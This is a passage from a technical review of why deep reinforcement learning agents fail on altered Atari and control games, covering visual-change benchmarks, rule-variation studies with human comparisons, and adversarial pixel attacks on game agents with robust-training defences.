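Translating the later levels into the look of the first raised the agent's scores to 5,350 on levels 2 and 3 and 2,050 on level 4. The agent again drove fast, stayed on the road and recovered from collisions. This approach took about 250,000 frames of play per level, while an agent learning a level from scratch needed between 12 million and 31 million frames to do as well.

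The recovery was only partial, partly because the translator turned brightly coloured cars red or left cars out altogether. Driving into a brightly coloured car earns 1,000 points, but the agent avoided these cars once they looked like ordinary traffic. It also crashed into cars that the translator had left out.

The Road Fighter levels differ in layout as well as scenery. The road is very narrow on level 3 and turns suddenly on level 4, so the agent had to do things it had never practised. The Road Fighter result shows that the failure isn't limited to Breakout or to artificial decorations, but the Breakout result is clearer evidence about the effect of appearance.

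### Photographs and video in the background

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, took 16 Atari games, most with black backgrounds, and replaced the black parts of the screen with videos of driving cars. They trained agents with four algorithms, including PPO and DQN. The agents failed completely in some games and performed only slightly worse in others. They saw the videos during training as well as testing, so the results show how hard it is to learn in a cluttered scene rather than how well a trained agent copes with a new one.

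Zhang and colleagues also tested tasks in which the agent moves a simulated body, and video backgrounds made little difference there. When they replaced the whole image with random noise, agents trained with PPO and A2C learned to move just as well, because they had found a sequence of movements that worked without using the image. This is their most useful finding for later tests, because an agent that ignores the screen will pass any test that changes only how the game looks. A small generalization gap is therefore evidence of robustness only if the agent needs the image to play.

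In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) did test agents zero-shot, on six tasks that also involve moving simulated bodies. The agents trained on clean images and then faced new colours, camera angles or backgrounds. The best agents kept at least half their score until colours had shifted by 60 per cent of the full range, but they lost half when a new background, too faint to see easily, was blended in at a strength of less than 10 per cent.

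The changes also did more harm in combination than expected from their separate effects. One type of agent trained with such distractions kept 81 per cent of its score under mild camera changes, 101 per cent under colour changes and 41 per cent with video backgrounds. If these effects were independent, it would have kept about 33 per cent (0.81 × 1.01 × 0.41) when facing all three, but it kept 21 per cent. Tests that alter several things at once therefore can't show how much each one contributed.

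### The theorem behind KAGE-Bench

KAGE-Bench (Cherepanov et al., ICML 2026) uses a simple platform game in which a character runs to the right and jumps over obstacles. It changes one visual property at a time while keeping the rules and rewards fixed. The benchmark has 34 pairs of appearances, one for training and one for testing, grouped into six suites by what changes.

Cherepanov and colleagues also prove what a gap in such a test means. The proof builds on π_ξ(a | s), the chance that a pixel agent takes action a in state s under visual settings ξ, which they call the induced state policy. The theorem is

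J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M).

On the left, the agent π plays the game from images drawn with settings ξ. On the right, an imaginary player receives the true state directly and acts with the probabilities in π_ξ. Their average returns are equal. Subtracting the equation for the new settings ξ′ from the equation for the training settings ξ gives the gap:

J(π; M_ξ) − J(π; M_ξ′) = J(π_ξ; M) − J(π_ξ′; M).

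An appearance-only gap is therefore the difference in score between two induced state policies.

The proof follows a single step of play. The game draws an image o from the state s, the agent picks an action a from the image, and the game moves to a new state that depends only on s and a, so the image affects the future only through the action. Averaging over all the images the game might draw gives each action the probability π_ξ(a | s), and the rule for the next state is the same for both players. Since the two players also start in the same way, their sequences of states and actions have the same distribution. So does anything calculated from those sequences, such as the distance travelled or whether the player finishes.

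A game with two states makes this concrete. At each step a ball falls on the left or the right with equal probability, and the player earns a point by moving to the correct side. During training the screen is always dark, and the agent has learned to move to the correct side 90 per cent of the time. With the new visual settings, half of the frames are bright. The agent has never met a bright frame, and it happens to respond to any of them by moving right with probability 0.8. Its chance of moving correctly is now:

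| True state | Training look | New look |
|---|---|---|
| Ball on the left | 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55 |
| Ball on the right | 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.85 |

The columns are the two induced state policies. Over ten steps, the agent averages 10 × 0.90 = 9 points with the training look and 10 × (0.55 + 0.85)/2 = 7 points with the new one. Most of the 2-point loss comes from balls on the left. A player who always knew where the ball was, but moved correctly with the probabilities in the last column, would also average 7 points.

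The theorem removes the objection that weakened the Vicarious results, that the altered game may have been harder. But it also holds for unfair images, even a blank screen, and it doesn't explain why the agent acts differently.

The formula also applies only to agents that react to the current image. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent had a memory, so its action in a given state also depended on earlier frames, and a single table matching states to actions can't describe its behaviour. The general lesson still holds for that agent because the decorations didn't change the game's rules.

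Tests that change only a game's appearance can reveal that an agent depends on irrelevant visual details, but passing them doesn't show that the agent knows what a paddle or a wall is for, because it never has to use that knowledge in a new way.

### Which changes do the most damage

Cherepanov and colleagues used PPO to train agents on single colour frames, with ten training runs for each pair. An episode counts as a success if the character travels at least 490 units in 500 steps. The table gives the average share of successful episodes under the training look and the new look, and how much of their distance the agents lost under the new look.

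| What changes | Pairs | Success, training look | Success, new look | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole image (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |
| Added light sources | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Extra figures or shapes on the screen | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
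| The character's own look | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |

The clearest result comes from removing colour. Agents that succeeded in every episode of the ordinary game succeeded in 2 per cent of episodes when it was shown in black and white, a change that would hardly trouble a person. Some of the other filters are far harsher, such as one that multiplies the contrast by 128. The tables contain no human scores that would show which filters are fair tests.

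The average for background changes combines very different results. Agents trained on a plain black background fell from 0.90 to 0.07 when the background turned purple and to 0.01 when it turned to noise. Agents trained with one photograph behind the game and tested with another only fell from 0.94 to 0.85. A plain black background probably gives the network nothing to learn to ignore, while even one photograph contains many colours and edges.

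Changing the character mattered less. Turning a teal circle pink reduced success from 0.99 to 0.85, and replacing a skeleton with a clown reduced it from 0.60 to 0.55. The agents still responded to the character, since success fell from 0.75 to 0.06 when seven shapes identical to it appeared on the screen. Adding a crowd of differently drawn figures had no effect.

Return does not always reveal these failures. Switching from one photograph to another lowered the agents' return by 170 points, and recolouring the platforms from cyan to red lowered it by a similar amount, 161. But the success rate fell by about a tenth with the new photograph and by nearly two thirds with the red platforms.

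Success rates can also mislead because the target is strict. The character moves about one unit per step, so an agent that loses more than roughly ten of its 500 steps fails the episode. With red platforms, the agents still covered 96 per cent of their usual distance. They could still play, but they hesitated or stumbled often enough to miss the target. The drop was much larger with noise in place of a black background, when they lost 73 per cent of the distance.

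A rule that ignores the image and always presses "right" and "jump" still reaches the target in 59 per cent of episodes, although its return is about −5,000 because each jump loses 10 points. Trained agents succeeded much less often than this rule when an image filter was applied. They jump sparingly, which improves their return in the ordinary game but makes them more likely to fail when they misjudge the obstacles.

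If anything, the published success rates overstate the agents' performance. For each training run, Cherepanov and colleagues recorded the highest success rate reached at any checkpoint, separately for each of the two looks. A single finished agent would often do worse with the new look than the table shows.

The order of the suites may not hold in general, because Cherepanov and colleagues picked the pairs after a trial run with the same kind of PPO agent. They warn that other agents may fail in other places. Stone and colleagues, who used different tasks, different agents and milder settings, had found that colour changes did the least harm. In both studies, an unfamiliar background could ruin the performance of an agent trained on a plain one.

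Later algorithms have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that agents trained on standard Atari games with DQN, PPO and C51 (a successor to DQN) all performed worse, to varying degrees, on altered versions of the games, including recoloured ones.

In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) tested agents on control tasks with seven kinds of visual change. Some of the agents plan ahead using a learned model of their surroundings, and the researchers argue that this makes them more vulnerable to visual changes. A planning agent converts the image into an internal state and predicts a series of future states, each from the one before, so a mistake in reading the image can grow with every step. On six tasks where a perfect episode earns 1,000 points, two standard planning agents averaged 599 and 635 under the changes, and a standard agent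 without planning averaged 626. The planning agents were therefore not clearly worse, but all three scored well below the 778 that Park and colleagues reached with a planning agent trained to withstand visual change.

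## Tests that change the rules or layout, compared with human players

A lower score after a rule or layout change may only mean that the new game is harder, as it probably was with Vicarious's middle wall. Later researchers accounted for this by training new agents on the changed game to see what score is possible, by making games easier instead of harder, and by having people play both versions.

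### Atari's own game modes

Many Atari cartridges offer alternative modes and difficulty settings, which their designers added to entertain players. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default version of each of four games, then tested it without further training on nine other versions of those games. For comparison, they also trained new DQN agents for 50 million frames on each of the nine. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

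| Game | What changes | Default agent, default game | Default agent, changed game | New agent trained on changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | More and faster vehicles, including buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway | The same, and a collision sends the player back to the start | 31.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Freeway | Some cars speed up and slow down | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Hero | Play starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
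| Hero | Play starts at a still later level | 9,034 | 34 | 326 |
| Breakout | Bricks are invisible until the ball hits them | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move from side to side | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders | The same, and the player's ship is wider | 699 | 140 | 699 |
| Space Invaders | Aliens are invisible until hit | 699 | 179 | 518 |

The clearest result is from Space Invaders, where agents trained in the default game lost almost two thirds of their points when the shields moved. Moving shields don't make the game harder for DQN, since agents trained with them scored slightly more than agents in the default game. The default agents' score of 259 with moving shields is barely above the 244 points a player can get in the default game by repeating one well-chosen action.

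In Hero, where the player rescues miners trapped in a series of mazes, much of the drop comes from difficulty. Even the new agents scored only 1,425 points when they started at level 5, against 9,034 in the default game. But the default agent scored 82 points there, about the same as repeating a single action (76). Farebrother and colleagues note that this agent could reach level 3 and sometimes level 4 in the default game, and that level 5 adds very little that is new. They suspect that it had memorised routes through the early mazes.

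The default agent lost the least in Breakout, where it kept about 60 per cent of its score when the bricks were invisible. This is probably because a player can return the ball without seeing the bricks. The new agents' scores varied widely between training runs in this version, so the true gap between them and the default agent is uncertain.

In Freeway, the simplest of the four games, the player moves a chicken up across a busy road and scores a point each time it reaches the other side. In a version where some cars change speed, the default agent made about half as many crossings as an agent trained on that version. In the version with buses and faster traffic, it made almost none and scored less than the 5 points earned by repeating a single action.

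However, the new agents' scores are not always a good basis for comparison. Farebrother and colleagues describe these scores as, in theory, the most that DQN can achieve in a given version, but in the hardest version of Freeway the new agents scored nothing after 50 million frames. An untrained agent almost never crosses such a road by accident, so it has no reward to learn from. The default agent's score of 0.1 in that version is therefore weak evidence of what it had failed to learn.

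Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent on the other versions after every 500,000 frames of training. In the two versions with buses, its scores first rose and then fell as it kept training on the default version. So the agent had learned to play in a way that carried over to the new traffic, but further training replaced this with habits that worked only in the default version. The other three games didn't show such a clear rise and fall.

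Dropout and L2 regularization, two standard methods for reducing overfitting, helped somewhat. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on a few of them, and L2 regularization penalizes large weights. With both methods, the default agent's scores in the three changed versions of Freeway rose from 0.2, 0.1 and 15.8 to 5.8, 4.4 and 20.6. The first two scores are still no better, within the margin of error, than those from repeating one action, and the score in Breakout went down.

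Dropout and L2 regularization were more useful when the agent could keep learning. After another 50 million frames of training on the changed version, the networks first trained with them beat agents trained from scratch in eight of the nine versions. Even without regularization, further training beat training from scratch in seven. Gamrian and Goldberg had found no such advantage for their Breakout agent. An agent that fails a changed game outright may therefore still have learned something useful for it, which a zero-shot score doesn't measure.

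### One filled line in Amidar

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues kept the rules of a game the same and changed only the agent's starting position. They used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along the lines of a grid and scores points the first time it covers each stretch of line. Five enemies patrol the grid, and touching one ends the episode. The team wrote its own version, called Intervenidar, so they could add or remove enemies and lines or put them in a chosen state.

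Witty and colleagues sort the positions in a game into three groups by how an agent could reach them. Some arise in the agent's normal play. Others could arise if it played differently, such as by making a few random moves or taking over from a person halfway through. The rest obey the game's rules but can't be reached from its usual start. Witty and colleagues argue that only good play in these unreachable positions rules out memorisation, because an agent with enough practice could have met all the others in training.

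The main example is a board with one stretch of line already filled in at the start. The player has slightly less to do than usual, and everything else is the same. A trained DQN agent earned about a tenth of its normal reward from this position, even though nobody had searched for a change that would fool the network.

To check the effect of difficulty in their other tests, Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on each changed condition, much as Farebrother and colleagues did. They also used a measure that depends less on difficulty, which compares DQN's own estimate of its future reward with what the agent then collected:

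error(s) = v̂(s) − v_π(s).

Here v_π(s) is the average reward the agent earns when it plays on from position s, and v̂(s) is the network's estimate of that average. Suppose the network estimates 300 points but the agent averages 30. The estimate is off by 270, even if 30 is the best possible score from that position.

Their version of Amidar is unusually predictable, which may explain part of the result. The agent always starts from the same place, and the enemies move on a fixed schedule. An agent can do well here by learning one good route, and the filled line may have pushed it off that route into positions it had rarely practised. Machado and colleagues had found that DQN was not simply replaying moves in the games they tested, but an agent can respond to the screen along a familiar route and still play badly from other positions.

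Witty and colleagues cite the Schema Network as proof that a learning program can play well from positions that cannot be reached in play, if it is given a suitable description of the game. They thought nobody had yet shown that a deep RL agent could learn to do this from pixels.

### Editing a game while it runs

Game modes limit researchers to the changes that Atari's designers included, and rebuilding a game takes a lot of work. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, modified the original games by changing their memory during play. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, which hold values such as each object's position and the number of lives left. HackAtari overwrites some of these bytes, and the game continues with the new values. For example, a program can stop a car by repeatedly writing the same value to the byte that stores the car's position.

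HackAtari can change only what the game stores in working memory. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders and punches monkeys, it can stop the monkeys from appearing, but it can't move the ladders because their positions are part of the cartridge's fixed program. Most of its changes therefore remove or freeze something, which suits an experiment on easier games.

Blüml and colleagues used the method in 2025 for the largest comparison so far between agents and people on altered Atari games. Their variations include:

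- **Freeway.** All the cars stand still.
- **Frostbite.** The player normally jumps between drifting blocks of ice. In the variation, the ice doesn't move.
- **Space Invaders.** The shields stand 1 or 3 pixels away from their usual place.
- **Pong.** The opponent is "lazy" and doesn't move as it did in training.

On a poster about the study, the team divides the variations into strict simplifications and changes that leave the difficulty as it was.

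### How the pixel agents did

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of pixel agent on 17 games, after 200 million frames of training on the original versions. The agents were DQN, three of its descendants (MDQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. They also tested object-centric agents, which lost less performance on average.

All six pixel agents did much worse in the altered games. IMPALA's average human-normalised score fell by 0.5, and the other five agents' scores fell by between 1.0 and 1.4. Most of the agents therefore lost more than the full gap between random play and the reference human. Even IMPALA, the best of the six, lost over half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

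The most striking failure is in Freeway, where the chicken can only move up, move down or wait. A player has almost nothing to decide when no cars are moving, yet Blüml and colleagues list crossing a road with no moving cars among the simple tasks that their agents fail. The agents may have learned to go when the cars reached certain positions, which stationary cars never reach. An agent that had learned to cross the road and avoid cars would be unlikely to fail this task.

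Farebrother and colleagues had already found that Freeway agents fail when the traffic gets heavier, but a person would also do worse on a busier road. Added difficulty can't explain a failure when the cars are stopped.

### A gain of 7,064 per cent

Not all the changes lowered the agents' scores. Asterix, in which the player collects some objects and avoids others, has a variation called "obelix". IMPALA scored 3,543 points in the original game and 240,218 in this variation.

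Blüml and colleagues report such changes as a percentage of the agent's original margin over random play:

(changed score − original score) / (original score − random score).

For IMPALA in Asterix the result is 7,064 per cent, which implies that random play scores about 190 points in the original game. But random play also scores about nine times as much in the "obelix" variation, even though it has no skill to transfer. So part of IMPALA's gain must come from the variation itself, which either gives more points or is easier to survive. A ninefold rise would have taken IMPALA's score to about 32,000. Its actual score is more than seven times that, so IMPALA benefited from the change much more than random play did, perhaps because a skilled player survives long enough to collect many more of the available points.

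The example also shows why a plain average of these percentages is misleading. An agent that drops to the level of random play loses 100 per cent and can't usually lose much more, but gains have no such limit. If IMPALA had lost all its skill in the other 14 games, the average over all 15 would still be a gain of about 378 per cent. The number of games in which IMPALA lost more than half its margin, 10 out of 15, avoids this problem and is a better guide to its performance.

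Percentages also remove the difference in skill between the players. In another invented example, a beginner's margin over random play rises from 50 points to 75 after the change, while an agent's falls from 1,000 to 500. The beginner has gained 50 per cent and the agent has lost 50 per cent, but the agent is still the far better player. The percentages therefore compare how well people and agents adapt to the change, and don't show which of them plays the changed game better.

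### People in the same games

The people in the study practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played its variation. They improved markedly in 11 of the 15 games but did worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

Blüml and colleagues report the size of their study inconsistently. The main text gives 134 participants, but according to the appendix, 160 people finished and the team kept 128 of them. The paper also gives the number of variations as both 30 and 32, and its full list has 32. These discrepancies are too small to affect the result. The number of people per game matters more. If each person played only one of the 15 games, each game had eight or nine players, which is few for judging any single game.

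The more serious problem is that everyone played the original first. Most people are still improving after 15 minutes with a new game, so their scores would probably have risen in a second session even if nothing had changed. A control group that played the original twice would have shown how much of the gain came from practice, but the paper doesn't describe one. The agents couldn't improve between sessions in this way because their weights stayed fixed during the test. They had also already trained for 200 million frames, about 3,700 times as much practice as a person got in 15 minutes.

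People could also learn while they played the variation, so their test was less strictly zero-shot than the agents'. The sample game page in the appendix names the change, so a participant could read about it in advance, whereas an agent has to work out from the screen alone that the cars have stopped.

Fatigue is a weaker objection because tired players should do worse in the second session. It can't explain why people improved, although it may have contributed to the lower scores in Ms. Pac-Man.

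The study is therefore poor evidence that simplifying a game makes people better at it by any particular amount. It is much stronger evidence that people don't lose most of their skill, because practice might turn a small drop into a small gain but is unlikely to hide such a large loss in game after game. The result also provides human evidence missing from the work of Kansky and colleagues and of Gamrian and Goldberg, who assumed without testing that people would cope with their altered games.

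Blüml and colleagues chose the variations partly because agents failed them, so the figure of 10 games out of 15 can't be used to estimate how often IMPALA would fail after a typical change. The selection also favours people in the comparison, since nobody looked for changes that confuse people but not agents. Such changes probably exist. For example, scrambling all of a game's colours at every step would trouble a person but not an agent that had found a sequence of moves that works without the screen. Still, Marcus's argument requires only examples, typical or not, where the agent fails even though the game stays the same in every way that matters to a person, and the study provides several.

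### Later tests with rebuilt games

As of late 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the comparison with people, but others have started using HackAtari to test their own designs. Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) used its versions of Pong and 25 variations of Breakout in *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested whether what they had learned carried over to HackAtari variations.

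The closest thing to a replication is *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind HackAtari. It rebuilds more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. An agent can play 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour, so researchers can quickly train many agents and test each on many variations. Because the group wrote the games, it can also change things that HackAtari can't change, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo.

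The researchers trained pixel agents with PPO on 15 of these games, with three runs per game of 10 million steps each, and tested them zero-shot on the variations. The agents lost performance in most cases, including when the game was simplified or only an object's appearance changed. Since the games run on entirely new code, the earlier failures can't all be a side effect of editing the console's memory. However, the agents are of a familiar type, and the same research group chose the variations.

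Delfosse and colleagues also report the size of each change in performance, regardless of direction. This number stays well above zero, which they take as a sign that the drops are "consistent collapses". But the measure counts both gains and losses as positive, so even random variation between test games would push it above zero. The evidence for the drops is in the signed results, which are mostly negative.

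Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that not every variation is a meaningful test, since some alter the goal of the game, its difficulty or the best way to play it. JAXtari can, for example, turn a bonus into a penalty. A player cannot know this before touching the object, so an agent that goes straight for it has made no mistake. Delfosse and colleagues recommend that researchers report changes to appearance, movement and reward separately, and state whether each makes the game easier or harder. Their headline figure combines different kinds of change across all 15 games, which makes it less informative than the results for single variations.

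Delfosse and colleagues rebuilt the games, aiming for versions that look and play like the originals and are about as hard to learn. They did not expect an agent trained on an original to play the rebuilt version well without further training, because small differences in the code are enough to disrupt its play. People, by contrast, helped check the new games by playing them side by side with the old ones.

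### What a benchmark score promises

If results on a game are weak evidence about performance on a slightly altered copy of it, they may be even weaker evidence about performance on other problems. Eugene Vinitsky, a reinforcement-learning researcher, makes a related argument in his August 2026 blog post *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*. He argues that every paper presenting a new RL algorithm implicitly makes a claim about generalization. In his view, readers care about Atari scores only because they want to know whether the improvement will carry over to another problem they want to solve, and a standard benchmark gives "only the weakest of evidence" for that.

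Vinitsky uses this to explain why researchers still rely on variants of PPO about ten years after its invention. Better algorithms may well exist, but higher scores on the usual benchmarks give readers little reason to believe that a new method will work for them. PPO's record of success in games, robotics and language models is more persuasive. In Vinitsky's view, this was less of a difficulty in image recognition because its main benchmark was close enough to the problems people cared about. RL is meant to work on almost any problem, so it has no obvious equivalent.

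This claim is about algorithms, while the experiments with altered games test trained agents. An algorithm can generalise in Vinitsky's sense, by learning each new problem from the beginning, without ever producing an agent that copes with a change it hasn't practised. PPO, for example, has worked as a training method on a very wide range of problems, but the agents it produces often fail when someone changes the game they trained on.

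Vinitsky proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks and agreeing on a rule for ranking the results. Fast game software makes this practical, although Vinitsky concedes that the games may still have little to do with the problems people want to solve. A larger collection of games would help with brittleness only if researchers also tested the trained agents on versions the agents had never played. Otherwise, an agent could master many games while still depending on details such as the movement of the cars in Freeway.

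## Tiny image changes computed to make the agent fail

In the experiments so far, people chose what to change about a game. Huang and colleagues instead kept the game the same and computed adversarial perturbations, the tiny changes to each frame that would most disrupt the agent's next move.

### The fast gradient sign method

The calculation comes from research on image classifiers and is easiest to follow for a system that just adds up its inputs. Suppose a score is

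g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x's are brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and the w's are fixed weights. An attacker may change each input by an amount ηᵢ, up to ε in either direction, and wants to raise g as far as possible. The change adds w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ to the score. The attacker can choose each term separately, so the best choice is to brighten a pixel by the full ε if its weight is positive and darken it by ε if its weight is negative:

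η = ε · sign(w).

DQN has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.001, a thousandth of the range from black to white. If the attacker brightens pixels with positive weights and darkens those with negative weights, each input adds 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, and together they add 1.41. Random brightening and darkening would make most of these contributions cancel out, leaving a typical total of 0.00005 × √28,224, or about 0.008. The matched change has √28,224 = 168 times the effect of a random change of the same size.

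In the earlier Breakout example, the network's outputs are 3.6 for "move left" and 3.1 for "do nothing", so g, the second output minus the first, is −0.5. The chosen change raises g to 0.91, so the agent stays where it is and misses the ball. The random change leaves g at about −0.49, and the agent still moves left.

A real network isn't linear, but it behaves almost linearly close to any one image, and Huang and colleagues note that these nearly linear regions are often surprisingly large. The attacker can therefore replace the weights with the gradient, which measures how strongly each input affects the output at that image:

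η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

J measures how far the network is from choosing its usual action. Huang and colleagues assume that a well-trained agent's highest-scoring action is the right one and set J = −log p, where p is the probability of that action. DQN doesn't produce probabilities, so they convert its outputs into probabilities for the attack. The four outputs in the Breakout example (3.1, 3.0, 3.6 and 2.2) give "move left" a probability of 0.42, so J is 0.88. If the attack lowered the probability to 0.20, J would rise to 1.61.

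### Results on four Atari games

Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, A3C and TRPO to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. TRPO is a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far each update can move the policy. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five agents, kept up to three of the best and averaged scores over ten playthroughs.

With ε = 0.001, the attack cut the score by half or more in many cases. All three algorithms were vulnerable, and DQN was generally the most vulnerable.

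The attacker doesn't need access to the target network. Huang and colleagues also computed changes that would fool one agent and applied them to another that had trained separately on the same game. These attacks were weaker, especially when the two agents had trained with different algorithms, but they still lowered the score significantly in most games. Separately trained networks share so much of this vulnerability that it can't be an accident of one network's random starting weights.

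A change of 0.001 has little practical use, however. Ordinary image files store brightness in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels about 0.0039 apart. The change is only a quarter of one level, so an ordinary image file can't store it, and an agent that rounded its inputs to 8 bits would remove it. An attacker would have to change numbers inside the agent's own software, and anyone with that much access could probably just change the agent's actions. The result does show how sharply the network's choice can vary between nearly identical inputs. Many later studies use ε = 1/255, the smallest change that survives rounding. In the linear example, a change of this size would shift the score by 5.5.

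### Changing a few pixels or a few frames

Huang and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate the same total change on a few pixels, choosing the input values with the largest gradients. With ε = 0.001, the total is 0.001 × 28,224 = 28.2, enough to turn about 28 input values from black to white. For a given ε, concentrating the change did more damage than spreading it over the whole image, although a person could see the altered pixels.

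In one frame of Pong, the most harmful change within this limit was a "fake" ball drawn below the real one. The agent missed the real ball and lost the point. A second ball might well mislead a person too. The example is also slight evidence that the agent's choices depended on the ball, because a fake ball would be unlikely to fool an agent that ignored the real one.

An attacker can also save effort by choosing when to interfere. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested this on an A3C agent playing Pong. Changing only every tenth frame had little effect. In a second attack, they changed frames only when the agent's own estimate of future reward was high, which usually meant it was about to score. Both attacks changed about the same number of frames per game (125 and 120), but the second was far more effective. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues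 (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, a 2017 method by Lin and colleagues also attacks only at chosen moments, and plans its changes to lure the agent into a particular situation.

Computing a pattern on every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing a new one for each frame. The harmful pattern evidently changes slowly during play, and in some games it hardly changes. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) collected the gradients from many frames and found the single pattern that best summarised them. She then measured how well the pattern from one set of games fitted another set, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an ordinary agent, the fit was 0.99 in Freeway but 0.49 in Pong.

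Kos and Song also compared computed changes with random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the agent. Severe damage required noise of up to 0.05 but a computed change of only 0.001, a ratio of about 50. For their images of 42 × 42 = 1,764 pixels, the linear calculation predicts a ratio of √1,764 = 42. The two ratios roughly agree, although the noise was not quite the kind the calculation assumes.

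### Training agents to resist

One defence is to train agents on attacked frames. When Kos and Song did this, their Pong agent learned to resist the fast gradient sign method, even with changes larger or smaller than those it had trained on. But Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of training mostly fails against stronger attacks. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the image in several small gradient steps while keeping it within ε of the original. A DQN agent trained with half its frames attacked averaged 10.1 points out of a possible 21 in Pong without attacks. Under PGD it scored −21, the lowest possible score.

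*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why adversarial training is harder to apply to agents than to classifiers. A classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next, but an agent's bad move leads to a worse position, which the next attack can worsen further. Attacks that are too strong during training leave the agent with almost no rewards to learn from, while attacks that are too weak don't make it robust.

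Zhang and colleagues first formalized the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the game is in state s, an adversary ν shows the agent a false observation ν(s). The agent acts on that observation, but the game continues from the true state. The adversary must choose ν(s) from a set B(s) of permitted observations. For Atari, B(s) contains every image in which no pixel differs from the true frame by more than a small amount ε.

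The value of a position under the worst possible adversary is then

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) · [expected reward + γ · Ṽ(s′)], summed over actions a,

where s′ is the next true state. The setting resembles the one in the KAGE-Bench theorem, except that an adversary picks the worst image at every step.

Making an agent resistant to attacks can lower its score when there is no attack. Consider a game with three states, in each of which one of two actions earns a point. An agent that always picks the right action collects a discounted total of 100, but an adversary that can present any state as any other can make it choose wrongly every time and earn nothing. An agent that tosses a coin earns 50 on average, with or without the adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some games with this kind of adversary, no single policy is best in every state.

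They also prove that the loss from an attack is limited by how much the agent's action probabilities can change within the ball:

largest loss ≤ α · largest change in action probabilities.

With γ = 0.99 and at most one point per step, the constant α is about 19,800, while the agent's discounted total can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point. But the loss is exactly zero if the agent's action never changes anywhere in the ball, and the training method aims to keep the action unchanged.

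For DQN, the method adds a penalty to the usual training. At each frame it looks for the image in the ball that most favours some other action over the agent's usual choice a*. The penalty is

max( Q(ŝ, best other action) − Q(ŝ, a*), −c ),

where c is a small margin. Suppose the agent normally moves left, but in the worst image "do nothing" scores 3.5 and "move left" 3.2. The penalty is 0.3, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Once "move left" is ahead by at least c even in the worst image, the penalty stops falling and training leaves that frame alone.

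PGD searches for the worst image but may miss it. The program can instead calculate limits on how far each output could move anywhere in the ball. These limits often overestimate the movement, but if the usual action's output stays highest even under them, no permitted attack can change the action. For ε = 1/255, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee every action of their Pong agent this way, but just under half of their Road Runner agent's actions.

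### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Several defences build on this one, which its inventors call SA-DQN. RADIAL calculates the range of values each output could take within the ball, and penalises overlap between the ranges of better and worse actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, introduced CAR-DQN. CAR-DQN trains the network to match DQN's usual target even for the worst image in the ball, so it reduces

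| r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |,

and it gives more weight to the moves where this error is largest.

The table gives average scores over 50 games under PGD attacks. In Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes robbing banks. The defended agents were all trained with ε = 1/255, so the attacks at 5/255 are stronger than any used in their training. The versions shown calculate limits rather than searching with PGD.

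| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, 1/255 | SA-DQN, 1/255 | SA-DQN, 5/255 | RADIAL, 5/255 | CAR-DQN, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| Bank Heist | 1,317 | 22 | 1,232 | 1,030 | 1,093 | 1,191 |
| Road Runner | 41,492 | 0 | 44,960 | 3,074 | 23,248 | 15,592 |

A change of one brightness level makes the undefended agent fail in all four games. RADIAL and CAR-DQN almost solve the problem at that size, keeping practically all of their ordinary scores. At five levels (5/255), results vary by game and method. Testing with only one type of attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In Pong, RADIAL scored a perfect 21 under PGD at 5/255 but only 4.9 under another attack of the same size.

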